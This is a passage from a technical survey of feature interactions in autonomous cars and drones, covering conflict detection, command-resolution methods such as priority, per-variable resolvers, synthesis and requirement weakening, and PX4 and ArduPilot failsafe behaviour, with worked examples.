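| Cruise control, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Different throttle | 3 | 81 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Hard and soft braking | 44 or more | 158 hours |
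| Cruise control, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Throttle and brake | 4 | 34 minutes |
| Cruise control, lane guide | Throttle and steering | 3 | 11 minutes |
| Cruise control, collision avoidance | Throttle and brake | 15 or more | 231 hours |
| Collision avoidance, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Brake and throttle | 33 or more | 281 hours |

The conflict between cruise control and collision avoidance matches the worked example up to the point where the integration component has to choose. Establishing that the conflict existed took about five minutes, but the attempt to list the ways to reach it ran for more than nine days without finishing, because parts of the search exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory.

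The long list is still useful because it can show when a fix for one conflict would fail in another. An engineer who sees only the case in which collision avoidance requests hard braking and emergency-vehicle avoidance requests soft braking might give collision avoidance priority. But when collision avoidance requests soft braking and emergency-vehicle avoidance requests firmer braking, that priority makes the car brake too little.

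### What the model check guarantees

A check that found no conflict is much stronger evidence than a clean test run, because it covers every sequence of inputs, including ones no tester would think of. It shows that the two designs never issue contradictory commands of the kind the property describes.

The study has three limits that matter for emergencies. It covered only commands issued in the same step. Juarez Dominguez also defined a "temporal" interaction, in which one feature's command arrives while the previous command is still taking effect, but left its detection for future work. Her models had no failure modes, such as the fallback behaviour of a feature that has lost a sensor. They also left out the car's dynamics, so the checker could assign any sensor readings at each step, and commanding the brakes did not reduce the speed that the features read next.

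That last choice is safe for proving that conflicts are absent, because it includes everything a real car could do. It also includes things a real car could not do, such as an imminent collision that becomes a mild threat an instant later, so some of the reported paths may be impossible. A model in which braking doesn't slow the car can show that throttle and brake commands clash, but it can't answer the most important question, which is whether the car stops in time. It doesn't represent the half-second that caused the crash in the worked example.

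Adding the missing physics would require much more computation. Speed and distance vary continuously, but a checker of this kind needs a finite number of values. If an engineer describes each surrounding vehicle with only 100 positions and 50 speeds, one vehicle has 5,000 possible states and three have 125 billion combinations. The model of cruise control and collision avoidance already had about 117 billion reachable states without any traffic. Model checkers can store large sets of states compactly, so the computation needed doesn't simply multiply, but some of these searches had run out of memory even without the extra vehicles.

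Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that even simulated tests usually examine one self-driving car among traffic that the tester has set in advance. Such tests miss critical behaviour that emerges when several self-driving cars respond to each other, and each added car increases the number of combinations to test.

### Searching the code for warning signs

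Muscedere and colleagues gave up proof to handle larger systems. They analysed Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's self-driving software for a modified Lincoln sedan, which had 14 features and about 74,000 lines of code. Their tool needs neither requirements nor models of what the features should do. It reads the source code and records simple facts, such as which variables each function writes to and which other features each feature sends messages to. A query program then links these facts into chains. If a message from feature A triggers a function in feature B, and that function changes a variable that B later uses to choose between two actions, A may be altering B's behaviour.

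The tool looked for five patterns. One of the researchers then judged every warning.

| Pattern | What the tool looks for | Warnings | Impossible | Unlikely | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication loop | A feature's message leads back to itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple publishers | Several features send messages to one recipient and may drown each other out | 0 | – | – | – |
| Race condition | Messages from several features change the same variable | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
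| Behaviour alteration | A message changes a variable that controls what the recipient does | 1,368 | 1,021 | 225 | 122 |
| Publish alteration | A message changes whether the recipient sends messages of its own | 64 | 12 | 27 | 25 |
| Total | | 1,444 | 1,041 | 253 | 150 |

About 10% of the warnings were therefore "probable", which meant only that they deserved a closer look. The study did not establish how many were harmful. The one communication loop, for instance, was probably a routine signal for timing or debugging.

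The judgements were also uncertain. An Autonomoose developer agreed with the researchers about all 11 race conditions, but found a sample of ten behaviour alterations uninteresting, since a message is supposed to affect the feature that receives it. In a sample of ten publish alterations, the developer rated six as probable, including four the researchers had called unlikely. Those four involved long chains of function calls and assignments, which a developer could easily overlook. Muscedere and colleagues suggest ranking warnings by the length of the chain, which seems sensible because developers already know about the most direct connections.

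Without a ranking, an engineer would have to go through all 1,444 warnings. At ten minutes per warning, this would take 241 hours, or six working weeks, and produce 150 candidates for further investigation. Production cars have hundreds of features rather than 14. Engineers who find that nine in ten warnings need no further investigation may also start to skim, and could then miss a dangerous interaction almost as easily as if they had no list.

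A short list would not prove the software safe either, because in a check of the largest module, the tool found only 66% of the assignments from one variable to another. The tool also works from code alone, so it has no representation of the sideways force in the rollover caused by cruise control and lane centring. It could still flag that rollover if the two features exchanged messages or sent them to the same component.

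### Using expert knowledge to rule combinations out

Millet, Day and Joyce (2018), in *Morse*, turned the problem round and asked which features cannot interact. Their tool, Morse, takes short statements of the kind an expert could write before any detailed design exists. Four of their statements about Juarez Dominguez's features amount to the following:

- Reversing assistance affects the brakes in reverse gear, between 10 and 25 km/h.
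- Collision avoidance affects the brakes in drive, above 25 km/h.
- Emergency-vehicle avoidance affects the brakes and throttle in drive, at any speed.
- Cruise control affects the throttle in drive, at 40 km/h or more, if the driver has switched it on.

Morse draws these influences as a graph, adds that brakes and throttle both affect speed, and traces back from each shared point to the features that can affect it. A logic solver then checks whether those features' conditions can hold at the same time. A car cannot be in drive and reverse at once, so reversing assistance can't conflict with any of the others. Engineers need to examine only two situations. Between 25 and 40 km/h in drive, only collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance can both affect the speed. From 40 km/h, cruise control can affect it too.

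For all seven features, Morse reduced the 22 checks for shared actuators to six groups, which still contained all four conflicts found by model checking. One group has three features, so checking only pairs would leave eight checks. The comparison somewhat favours Morse because Millet and colleagues took their statements from the finished Stateflow models, though they argue that experts would probably have known the same things earlier.

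The groups of three are useful in themselves because a third feature can alter how two others interact. Juarez Dominguez considered pairs sufficient because no feature's output directly activates another feature, but the outputs change the car's speed, which other features read through their sensors. Morse can include physical links like this if an expert writes them down. Millet and colleagues entered wind and rain as features in an analysis of a 1993 Airbus landing accident in Warsaw.

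Morse relies on experts to state every influence, because it assumes that any influence nobody mentioned does not exist. If an expert forgets a condition, engineers only have to examine some extra combinations, but a forgotten influence may lead Morse to rule out a dangerous combination. This is a realistic worry, because the BMW experts had not known about more than half of the dependencies they were shown in their own areas. A search of the code like the one at Waterloo could supply some of the missing data links, but somebody would still have to think of influences outside the code, such as the slippery road.

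## Deciding which feature's command wins

Once a conflict is found, the car or drone still needs a rule for resolving it. The integration component has to send each actuator a single command, so it always applies some rule, even if nobody chose one. In the cruise-control crash, the rule was that the latest command wins. A program can sometimes repair a bad rule, but an engineer usually writes the first version.

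### A fixed order of priority

The simplest deliberate rule is to rank the features and follow the command of the highest-ranked one that is active. Ranking emergency braking above cruise control would have prevented that crash.

Telephone engineers relied heavily on ranking. Zimmer and Atlee (2005), in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, asked whether anyone could rank the hundreds of features a telephone service offers. They collected 35 from customer manuals, research papers and feature-interaction contests, sorted them by purpose, and ranked the categories instead of the individual features. For example, a feature that blocks calls to certain numbers must act after the one that translates nicknames such as "Mom" into numbers, or a forbidden call could get through. Within a category, the order may depend on what the subscriber or the company wants. For a call to a busy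 line, they might try call waiting first and use voice mail only if that fails.

Grouping features into categories saves a great deal of work. Bocovich and Atlee (2014) point out in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* that a developer who ranks n features may have to consider up to n! orders, or about 10⁴⁰ for 35 features. But Zimmer and Atlee did not claim that their categories would suit anything other than telephones.

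Ranking features also does more harm in a vehicle. A low-ranked telephone feature often still acts further along the chain, whereas in a car the integration component discards the lower-ranked feature's command. Which feature should win can also depend on the situation, as it did for collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance in Juarez Dominguez's models. When both features matter, any ranking disables a needed safety function, as when one feature steers around an obstacle while the other keeps the car in its lane.

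### One rule for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee resolve conflicts separately for each variable that the features control, such as acceleration or steering angle, rather than in the features themselves. Each variable has a small program called a resolver. The features run in parallel and send their commands to the resolvers, and each resolver combines its commands into one value. The resolver receives only the commanded values and a rough category for each, such as driver, safety or other, not which feature sent it.

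One study examined specifications of 24 car features and found only eight controlled variables, six of which more than one feature could change. Six resolvers, one for each of these variables, were therefore enough, even though 24 features form 276 pairs.

| Variable | Order of categories | How the resolver combines commands |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, safety, other | Takes the lowest |
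| Steering | Driver, other | Takes the average |
| Brake pressure | Safety, driver, other | Takes the highest, but averages safety commands if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | None | Shows each in turn, so the light may blink |
| Warning chime | None | Plays the most urgent |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, temperature | Takes the highest |

The brake rule applies the firmer braking request, whichever of the two safety features makes it, so it solves the problem that fixed priority could not solve in Juarez Dominguez's models. It also makes new features easier to add, because a developer only has to put a new feature's commands in a category, unless the feature controls something that has no resolver yet.

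Bocovich and Atlee proved that the resolvers never output two conflicting values for one variable, but the car can still break a requirement. Suppose one feature commands 10 degrees of left steering to avoid an obstacle and another commands 10 degrees right. A resolver that averages the two outputs a single steering angle of zero, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

The variables also affect each other. In the table, the driver outranks safety features for acceleration, but safety features outrank the driver for brake pressure. If the driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature brakes, the two resolvers could command engine power and hard braking together. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that brake pressure affects acceleration but leave such dependencies to future work. They were testing whether their language could express useful rules, and they say the rules didn't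 need to be right for that purpose. They also leave open what happens over many steps. For example, anti-lock braking and cruise control could make the car shudder by alternately lowering and raising its acceleration.

### Keeping the result smooth

In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) worked on both gaps. In addition to a target value, their features can send a rate of change, such as "slow down by 3 m/s every second", or a bound, such as "no faster than 90 km/h".

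Letting features send bounds reduces the shuddering. Suppose the driver sets cruise control to 100 km/h where the limit is 90. A speed-limit feature that can send only targets sends nothing until the car exceeds 90. It then slows the car and stops sending commands, and cruise control accelerates again. In simulation, the speed fluctuated around the limit. It fluctuated less when the feature sent a bound, because the resolver then took the limit into account at every step.

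If there is an emergency command, the speed resolver takes the lowest emergency acceleration. Otherwise it computes

a = min((B − v)/T, (V − v)/T, D)

Here v is the current speed, B is the lowest bound, V is the lowest target speed, D is the lowest acceleration that any feature requests, and T is a fixed time for reaching a new speed. The first term applies only if the car is above the bound. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s with cruise control set to 27.8 m/s, a slower vehicle ahead imposes a bound of 22.2 m/s, and the distance-keeping feature requests −3 m/s². With T at 2 seconds, the three terms are −1.4, +1.4 and −3, so the car brakes at 3 m/s².

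To handle variables that depend on each other, the steering resolver runs first and passes its angle to the speed resolver, which adds a bound that keeps the sideways acceleration below 1.176 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 400 metres, the bound is 78 km/h. Information can flow in only one direction, since otherwise each resolver would have to wait for the other.

Some manoeuvres should not stop halfway, so a lane-change feature requests permission from the resolvers before starting. They deny the request if a warning is active or another manoeuvre is under way. Once they grant it, they ignore commands from lane keeping, which would otherwise steer the car back. A driver's action or an emergency command can still abort the lane change. The feature does not try to recover after an abort, so the driver and the other features have to control a car that may be straddling two lanes.

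The case study started with public descriptions of 22 Bosch features and simulated 15 of them in PreScan, a driving simulator used by the car industry. In the hardest scenario, the car starts at 75 km/h with cruise control set to 100 km/h and accelerates smoothly to the 90 km/h speed limit. After 11 seconds, another car cuts in at 80 km/h, and the first car brakes sharply for about a second to restore a safe gap. When the driver requests a lane change, the resolver blocks it because a car is in the blind spot. It allows a later request once that car has gone, and the driver's car returns smoothly to the speed limit.

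These results are encouraging, but they don't give a failure rate, because they come from graphs of chosen scenarios and the researchers wrote the features themselves. The study also left out anti-lock braking, traction control, active steering and stability control. Such features act directly on an actuator and need precise optimisation, so Zibaeenejad and colleagues leave them to specially written control software. The study therefore doesn't cover the anti-lock problem in the 2010 Prius or the conflict between traction control and cruise control on a slippery road.

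The rule for speed is based on the assumption that a lower acceleration is more likely to be safe. This is usually true, but not for a car on a level crossing with a train approaching. A rule that uses only the commands can't distinguish this case from the usual one.

### Scoring a requirement

To choose a command by its consequences, software needs a way to measure how good each outcome would be. Kang (2021), in *Safe Composition through Dynamic Feature Interaction Resolution*, argued that vehicles need such methods because their features keep changing and because the available commands may all be unsafe. Kang's group states requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as altitude or speed must behave over time.

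Chu and colleagues give the example of a drone that must stay above 5 metres for the next two seconds:

□[0,2] (alt(t) − 5 > 0)

The square means "always" during the interval in brackets. A diamond, ◇, would mean "eventually", or at least once during the interval.

The robustness score, ρ, gives the margin by which the drone meets or misses the requirement. For a simple comparison, it is the amount on the left of the ">" sign. For "always" it is the smallest such amount in the interval, for "eventually" it is the largest, and for two requirements joined by "and" it is the smaller of their scores. If the drone's altitude is 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, then

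ρ = min(6 − 5, 3 − 5, 5.5 − 5) = min(1, −2, 0.5) = −2

The negative score means the drone broke the requirement, and at the worst moment it was 2 metres too low. If the requirement said "eventually" instead of "always", the same flight would score +1.

Scores in different units are hard to combine. Being 2 metres too low may be more or less serious than having 2% too little battery, so software that adds such scores has to scale them first. Choosing the scale is partly a judgement about which requirement matters more.

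### Computing a new command

*Property-Driven Runtime Resolution* (Raghavan et al., 2018) describes a method that uses a system requirement to choose between the features' own commands. The method picks the command that best satisfies the requirement in the current situation, so the preferred feature can change over time without a priority list. The method still fails if every feature's command is bad.

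Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, removed that restriction. When two features conflict, their method goes through a range of alternative commands and selects the one that best satisfies the requirements, as measured by robustness. One way to write the problem is

choose a to maximise min(ρ(R₁, sₐ), ρ(R₂, sₐ))

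where R₁ and R₂ are the requirements and sₐ is the predicted flight if the drone carries out command a. They demonstrated the method on safety features in an autonomous drone.

Chu and colleagues later adapted an example from that work, in which a surveillance drone has one feature that keeps it away from the edge of its map and another that evades a pursuing drone. A simplified version with invented positions shows how the methods differ. The drone can fly at up to 10 m/s in any horizontal direction. The edge of the map is 25 metres to its east, and the pursuer is 12 metres to its west, flying east at 8 m/s. For the next second, the drone must stay at least 20 metres from the edge and at least 10 metres from the pursuer.

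The evasion feature commands full speed east, away from the pursuer. The boundary feature commands full speed west, away from the boundary. If the pursuer holds its course for that second, the results are:

| Method | Drone's movement | Closest to pursuer | Score | Closest to boundary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to evasion | East at 10 m/s | 12 m | +2 | 15 m | −5 |
| Priority to boundary | West at 10 m/s | 0 m | −10 | 25 m | +5 |
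| Average of both commands | Hovers | 4 m | −6 | 25 m | +5 |
| Synthesis | East at 4 m/s, north at 9.2 m/s | 11 m | +1 | 21 m | +1 |

Giving priority to the boundary flies the drone head-on into the pursuer after two-thirds of a second. Averaging the commands leaves it hovering in the pursuer's path. Raghavan's approach would choose evasion, since missing a requirement by 5 metres is better than missing one by 10, but a requirement is still broken. Only synthesis satisfies both requirements, by flying the drone mostly north, a direction that neither feature requested.

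The escape depends on correctly predicting the pursuer's movement. If the pursuer turns north too, the 1-metre margin may disappear, so the software has to keep recalculating. Chu and colleagues also point out that the features must issue commands of the same type. The software can choose a velocity between two others, but it has no intermediate option when one feature commands landing and another commands flying on to a hospital.

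### Relaxing the requirements

Now suppose tall buildings stand to the north and south, so the drone can fly only east or west. The pursuer and the boundary start 37 metres apart. After one second the pursuer has advanced 8 metres, leaving 29. The two requirements together need 30, so no command can satisfy both.

Fixed priority would still send the drone 5 metres too close to the boundary or straight into the pursuer. Weakening instead relaxes the requirements as little as possible. At 5.5 m/s east, the drone ends the second 9.5 metres from the pursuer and 19.5 metres from the boundary, half a metre short of each required distance. Synthesis would choose the same speed here if it maximised the lower score. Unlike synthesis, weakening has the operator set a limit in advance on how far each requirement can be relaxed, and it can handle features whose commands are of different types.

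Chu and colleagues' software first detects that two features are trying to change the same thing, such as the drone's direction. It then predicts the flight with a model of the drone's position, speed, remaining battery and surroundings, and solves this problem:

- Minimise the total weakening of R₁ and R₂.
- Choose the weakened requirements and the drone's next N commands.
- Make sure that the predicted flight satisfies both weakened requirements.
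- Keep every weakening within the operator's limit.

The researchers express this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and all the relationships are linear. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for a solution. If it finds none within the limits, the software falls back on one of the original commands.

The solver can lower a threshold, shorten the period over which something must always hold, or extend the period in which something must eventually happen. Shortening a period needs care because it can hide a violation. The flight at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres breaks the altitude requirement by 2 metres. If the solver shortens the two-second period to its first instant, the flight passes with a score of +1, although the drone still drops to 3 metres.

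The experiments ran in a simulator with PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. They covered the surveillance drone and the organ-delivery drone, whose landing feature conflicts with its delivery planner when the battery runs low.

| Drone | Feature | Original requirement | Weakest version allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ delivery | Safe landing | Land if the battery is below 40% | Land if it is below 20% |
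| Organ delivery | Delivery planner | Fly fast enough to arrive on time | No weakening |
| Surveillance | Evasion | Stay more than 10 from the pursuer | Stay more than 2 away |
| Surveillance | Boundary | If within 20 of the boundary, get more than 20 away | Get more than 2 away |

For each drone, the researchers generated 25 random scenarios and ran each one four times. Two runs used fixed priority, with a different feature given the highest priority each time, and two used weakening, with a different feature as the fallback each time.

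Weakening, which compromises between the two features, had a higher average score across them than fixed priority for both drones. Fixed priority did better for the feature it favoured but much worse for the other. On the delivery drone, both methods had negative averages because the drone must either land or fly on, and each choice badly violates one requirement.

Results were mixed in the worst cases, which matter more for safety. Weakening kept the landing feature within its 20% limit even in its worst run, which fixed priority did not. But neither method always met the delivery requirement, which the researchers had declared too important to weaken. On the surveillance drone, the worst boundary score was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with fixed priority. Weakening roughly halved the violation but still broke the operator's limit, because the drone sometimes reached a position from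 which it could not avoid the boundary. The researchers concluded that their results did not support their prediction that weakening would guarantee the minimum requirements more strongly than priority.

This can happen to the drone between the buildings. Even the weakest allowed versions of the requirements, if their values are in metres, need 4 metres between the pursuer and the boundary. If the pursuer keeps coming at 8 m/s, the gap falls below 4 metres about 4.1 seconds after the start. From then on, the solver has no permitted answer, however fast it runs.

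Solving took 0.28 seconds on average, within the 0.5 seconds that PX4's control loop allowed per cycle, so the researchers noticed no disruption. However, they measured this on a six-core computer with 32 GB of memory, and they warn that weaker hardware or a more complex model could slow the method down. Even 0.28 seconds matters, because the pursuer in the example advances 2.2 metres in that time, more than twice the shortfall that the solver is sharing out. Per-variable rules, by contrast, need only a little arithmetic. Bocovich and Atlee had ruled out methods in which features negotiate over several rounds because many safety-critical systems can't wait for the negotiation to finish.

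### Should software be allowed to weaken a safety requirement?

An obvious objection is that a safety requirement offers little protection if the software can relax it when conditions get difficult. People set a 40% battery limit because they expect trouble such as low battery in turbulence. It would also be hard to certify a drone that can set its own limit in flight, or to assign blame if it crashed seconds after doing so.

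Chu and colleagues largely accept this. They say their method suits equally important requirements when the user will tolerate temporary degradation. They recommend fixed priority for features like emergency braking in a car, where even a small degradation is unacceptable. For other features, the operator's limits are supposed to provide protection.

I find the first part of this reply convincing and the second less so, since the limits failed in some runs. But the objection is weaker than it looks when no command can satisfy every requirement. Some requirement will then go unmet whatever the software does, and fixed priority can abandon the lower-ranked one completely. The objection is strongest when a command could satisfy them all and the software weakens a requirement anyway, perhaps because its model of the world is wrong.

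Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, build the distinction into their method. An engineer sorts the requirements into negotiable and non-negotiable, and the software may relax only the negotiable ones. The method is meant for a self-driving car that freezes because its rules leave it no legal move, such as one that must make way for an ambulance but may not cross the centre line or pass close to parked cars. The software computes the smallest total relaxation that makes some move possible. If the total is zero, some action already satisfied every requirement, and if it is higher, the requirements themselves conflict. For the surveillance drone, the total is zero in the open and 1 metre between the buildings.

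That minimum often doesn't settle what to do. Between the buildings, any speed from 5 to 6 m/s gives up 1 metre in total, and the speeds differ only in how much of it goes to the pursuer and how much to the boundary. Wu and Lyu compare tied options by their predicted consequences. For each nearby road user, they multiply the probability of a collision, its severity and the person's vulnerability, so a pedestrian counts for more than someone inside a car. The software then keeps the options that no other option matches or beats on every measure. People still have to choose among those, and to decide beforehand which requirements are negotiable.

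*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) returns to strict priority but ranks requirements instead of features. The planner first minimises the violation of the top requirement, then uses the next one to decide between plans that tie, and so on down the list. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The best plan leaves the lane, passes the vehicle without a collision and returns. A plan that makes more progress but never returns ranks lower, and one that hits the vehicle ranks last. Unlike fixed priority among features, this ranking lets lower requirements influence the plan whenever plans tie on the higher ones.

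Comparing long lists of scores is slow, so Halder and colleagues round each violation to a level and combine the levels into one number. With two requirements and 16 levels each, the total could be 16 times the first level plus the second, and the plan with the lower total wins. A plan with levels 2 and 15 totals 47, so it beats a plan with levels 3 and 0, which totals 48. A plan therefore can't make up for a worse level on the first requirement by doing better on the second. Wu and Lyu object that a fixed order like this can't adapt trade-offs to the situation. An engineer who has to justify the car's behaviour in advance may see this rigidity as an advantage.

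A system that relaxes its requirements should also tighten them again once the problem has passed. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats degradation and recovery together.

Engineers can also examine a weakening before a system is in use. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) presents a method that calculates how far a timing requirement must stretch or shrink for a degraded system to meet it. In one example, regulations require a mechanical ventilator to keep running for a set time after a power failure. If the degraded ventilator can guarantee only 90 minutes, the method produces that figure, and the people responsible can decide whether it is acceptable before the ventilator is used.

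## Why emergencies and short deadlines expose interactions

The methods for choosing between commands work only if the software has correctly identified the vehicle's situation and has time to act. Both conditions are hardest to meet in an emergency. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) says that feature-interaction failures often arise in "contingency or time-critical mission states", where they can be sudden, impossible to recover from and hard to reproduce. The paper gives no citation for this claim, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

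### Two kinds of state

In a contingency state, the system is responding to a fault or an unplanned event. In a time-critical state, nobody can make up for a late or ignored command. A vehicle can be in one state without being in the other.

| | Time to spare | No time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as planned | Cruising between waypoints | The last metre of a normal landing |
| Fault or unplanned event | Hovering on a full battery after losing the radio link | Losing a motor just after take-off |

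OSV's *CVE-2026-26741* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a time-critical state that occurs without any fault in the drone's hardware. After an automatic landing, the PX4 autopilot leaves the motors armed (ready to spin) until a timer disarms them. In versions 1.12 to 1.15, PX4 did not check the throttle stick if the pilot switched to manual mode during that interval. If the stick was up, the drone could shoot into the air out of control. The developers fixed this in version 1.16.

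*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contingency as a safety-relevant event that moves the system from one discrete mode to another. Examples include a brake fault and a car that suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction. Small sensor noise is not a contingency, because it doesn't change the mode. Engineers know in advance what form a contingency can take, but not when it will happen.

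### Who controls a drone

Chambers and colleagues describe a drone's software as layered. At the top, a mission program decides where the drone goes and what it does there. Below it, the autopilot keeps the drone stable, carries out movement commands and enforces safety checks. The two usually communicate through the MAVLink message protocol. A human pilot can also intervene with a handheld controller. The mission program, the autopilot and the pilot can each change the drone's mode.

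PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* explains the modes that matter most here:

| Mode | Who steers | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| OFFBOARD | Mission program | Follows a stream of commands for position, velocity or tilt |
| POSCTL (Position) | Pilot | Brakes and holds its position when the pilot releases the sticks |
| STABILIZED | Pilot | Levels itself when the pilot releases the sticks, but can drift and change height |
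| Return-to-launch (Return) | Autopilot | Climbs to a safe height, flies home or to another safe point, and lands |
| LAND | Autopilot | Lands immediately |

In OFFBOARD, the mission program must send a message twice a second to show that it is still running. If the messages stop for longer than a set timeout, the autopilot leaves the mode and starts a failsafe, according to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*. The pilot can take over by moving a stick quickly, by default through half its travel in about half a second. Holding the stick in one position has no effect, however far it is from the centre, and a frightened pilot could easily get this wrong.

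Mission programs can also send commands through ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. PX4 cannot distinguish these messages from its own, so a program that keeps sending them after the drone has left OFFBOARD mode can overwrite the autopilot's commands. PX4's developers warn of "unexpected, and possibly catastrophic, behaviour". The latest command also took effect in the cruise-control crash, but here a failsafe can create the conflict by changing the mode.

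### When several failsafes trigger together

When failures call for different responses, PX4 uses the most severe one. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the responses from mildest to most severe: a warning, hovering in place, Return, Land, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which turns off all controllers and can release a parachute. If losing the pilot's controller calls for Return and losing the ground station calls for Land, the drone lands.

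Most PX4 failsafes first make the drone hover for a set delay, so that the pilot can notice and override them. Moving the sticks doesn't override the failsafe during this delay, so the pilot has to switch modes instead. If an autonomous drone loses its position estimate, PX4 tries Return, then Land, and finally a plain descent, depending on how much position information remains.

This is fixed priority again, applied to actions instead of features. It is predictable, but the more severe action is not always the safer one. Under the settings above, a drone that loses both links over a lake would land in the water, even if it could have flown home. The right last resort also depends on the mission. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, describe a plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which a drone that cannot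 return home deliberately crashes into the sea to protect people and turbines. They rule this out for humanitarian deliveries, where nobody may know of a safe place to crash and the drone may be needed for further flights.

PX4's development version plans the Return route around forbidden areas, which the hypothetical drone in the L-shaped area needed. It also lets the operator add an inner fence that triggers a milder action before the drone reaches the outer fence. However, PX4 doesn't check whether alternative landing points are too close to the boundary. A drone returning to such a point triggers the inner fence on the way. If the operator has set the inner fence's action to Land, which outranks Return, the drone should land before it reaches its destination.

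ArduPilot, the other widely used open-source autopilot, has more exceptions for particular situations. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, a low battery triggers no action if the drone is already returning or landing. The same page recommends returning at one battery level and landing at a lower one. Read literally, the first rule would prevent that landing because the drone would already be returning, though this is presumably not intended.

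Users have reported such overlaps. In the forum thread *Battery failsafe after touchdown when landing on RTL*, a user describes a battery failsafe that triggered at touchdown, a split second before the motors disarmed. The drone climbed 10 to 15 feet and landed again. In *Question about FS_OPTIONS*, another user had switched on two exceptions, one to continue an automatic mission after losing radio contact and one to continue landing during any failsafe. When the drone lost contact while landing at the end of a mission, the second exception took precedence, and the user asked about the order of priority.

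Any ranking of failsafes becomes unreliable if an operator sets the radio receiver to send the signal for "return" whenever it loses the pilot's controller. Like the telephone flash, the signal then has two meanings, since it can indicate either the pilot's choice or a lost connection. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* strongly advises against this setup because the autopilot receives what looks like an ordinary choice by the pilot. The signal can then override another failsafe, such as one for a low battery.

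### Two timers and a bridge

Chambers and colleagues mention that developers might make the mission program respond after 20 seconds without a signal and PX4 after 60, so that the program has 40 seconds to recover before PX4 responds. The following constructed example shows what can happen if the recovery takes 50 seconds.

A drone has flown along a river, passed under a bridge and stopped in the open on the far side, where it loses its only radio link. Its two features are:

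- **Recovery.** After 20 seconds, the mission program flies the drone back the way it came, to the last point where it had a signal. The point is 100 metres away, and the drone flies at 2 metres per second. The bridge covers the stretch between 70 and 90 metres along this route, 5 metres above the drone.
- **Autopilot failsafe.** After 60 seconds, PX4 makes the drone hover for 5 seconds and then starts Return, which begins with a climb at 2.5 metres per second to a height well above the bridge.

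| Seconds since link loss | Recovery alone | Failsafe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hovers in the open | Hovers in the open | Hovers in the open |
| 20 | Starts flying back | Still hovers | Starts flying back |
| 55 | Reaches the bridge | Still hovers | Reaches the bridge |
| 60 | Is halfway under it | Failsafe begins with a hover | Stops halfway under it |
| 65 | Comes out from under it | Starts to climb in the open | Starts to climb under the bridge |
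| 67 | Is 4 metres clear of it | Is climbing | Hits the bridge |
| 70 | Regains the link | Is climbing | – |

Each feature is correct alone, and the drone crashes only when both run. The 5-second hover is supposed to give the pilot time to intervene, but the pilot has no link to the drone.

Testers could easily miss this. The drone is under the bridge only between 55 and 65 seconds, so it would survive with the autopilot's timer set to 50 or 70 seconds.

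Lengthening the autopilot's timer to allow for the recovery may not prevent the crash, because a headwind can make the recovery take longer. If the wind slows the drone to 1.5 metres per second, the recovery takes 67 seconds and the drone is under the bridge from about 67 to 80 seconds after losing the link. A 75-second timer, which is ample on a calm day, would therefore cause the same crash.

Another option is to let the mission program postpone the autopilot's failsafe while recovering. But the failsafe also protects the drone if the mission program freezes, so the postponement needs a time limit, and whoever sets it faces the same uncertainty about the wind. A better repair might be to give Return information about the bridge, so that it leaves the covered stretch before climbing.

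PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the vehicle's own failsafe code in a web browser, so engineers can check which action PX4 would select under different conditions. This could confirm that Return starts when it should, but it would not reveal the crash, which also depends on the mission program's route and the bridge.

### Are interactions more common in these states?

The case for Chambers and colleagues' claim can be set out as follows:

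1. One fault can trigger several failsafes.
2. Failsafe code rarely runs, so its defects survive longer.
3. Control passes between the mission program, the autopilot and the pilot.
4. The software's assumptions about the current state go out of date.
5. Little time remains to correct a mistake.
6. So interactions are more frequent in these states, and they do more harm.

ArduPilot's documentation shows that one fault can trigger two failsafes. One failsafe handles unreliable position estimates, and the other flies the drone home without GPS. According to *EKF Failsafe* and *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, both trigger when at least two of the error measures for compass, position and velocity exceed a threshold for one second. The developers expect the usual cause to be a loss of GPS. The documentation does not show how often this overlap causes trouble.

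The second premise is mostly an assertion. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* explains that some failsafes are off by default in simulation to make the simulator easier to use, so a developer who never changes the settings won't test them there. But because failsafes matter for safety, a team may test them harder than ordinary flight. Without figures on how much testing each kind of code gets, we can't tell whether the premise is right.

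The third is true almost by definition, since most failsafes work by changing the mode. There is also some evidence that these changes cause problems. An ArduPilot drone that has started returning after a lost link keeps returning when the link recovers. The pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back to regain the earlier mode, and until then the switch position does not match the drone's mode. Chambers and colleagues cite a 2020 crash in which the operator did not at first notice that the drone had left position control. In their simulated take-offs, the same mode change failed every time or never, depending on when the pilot's command arrived.

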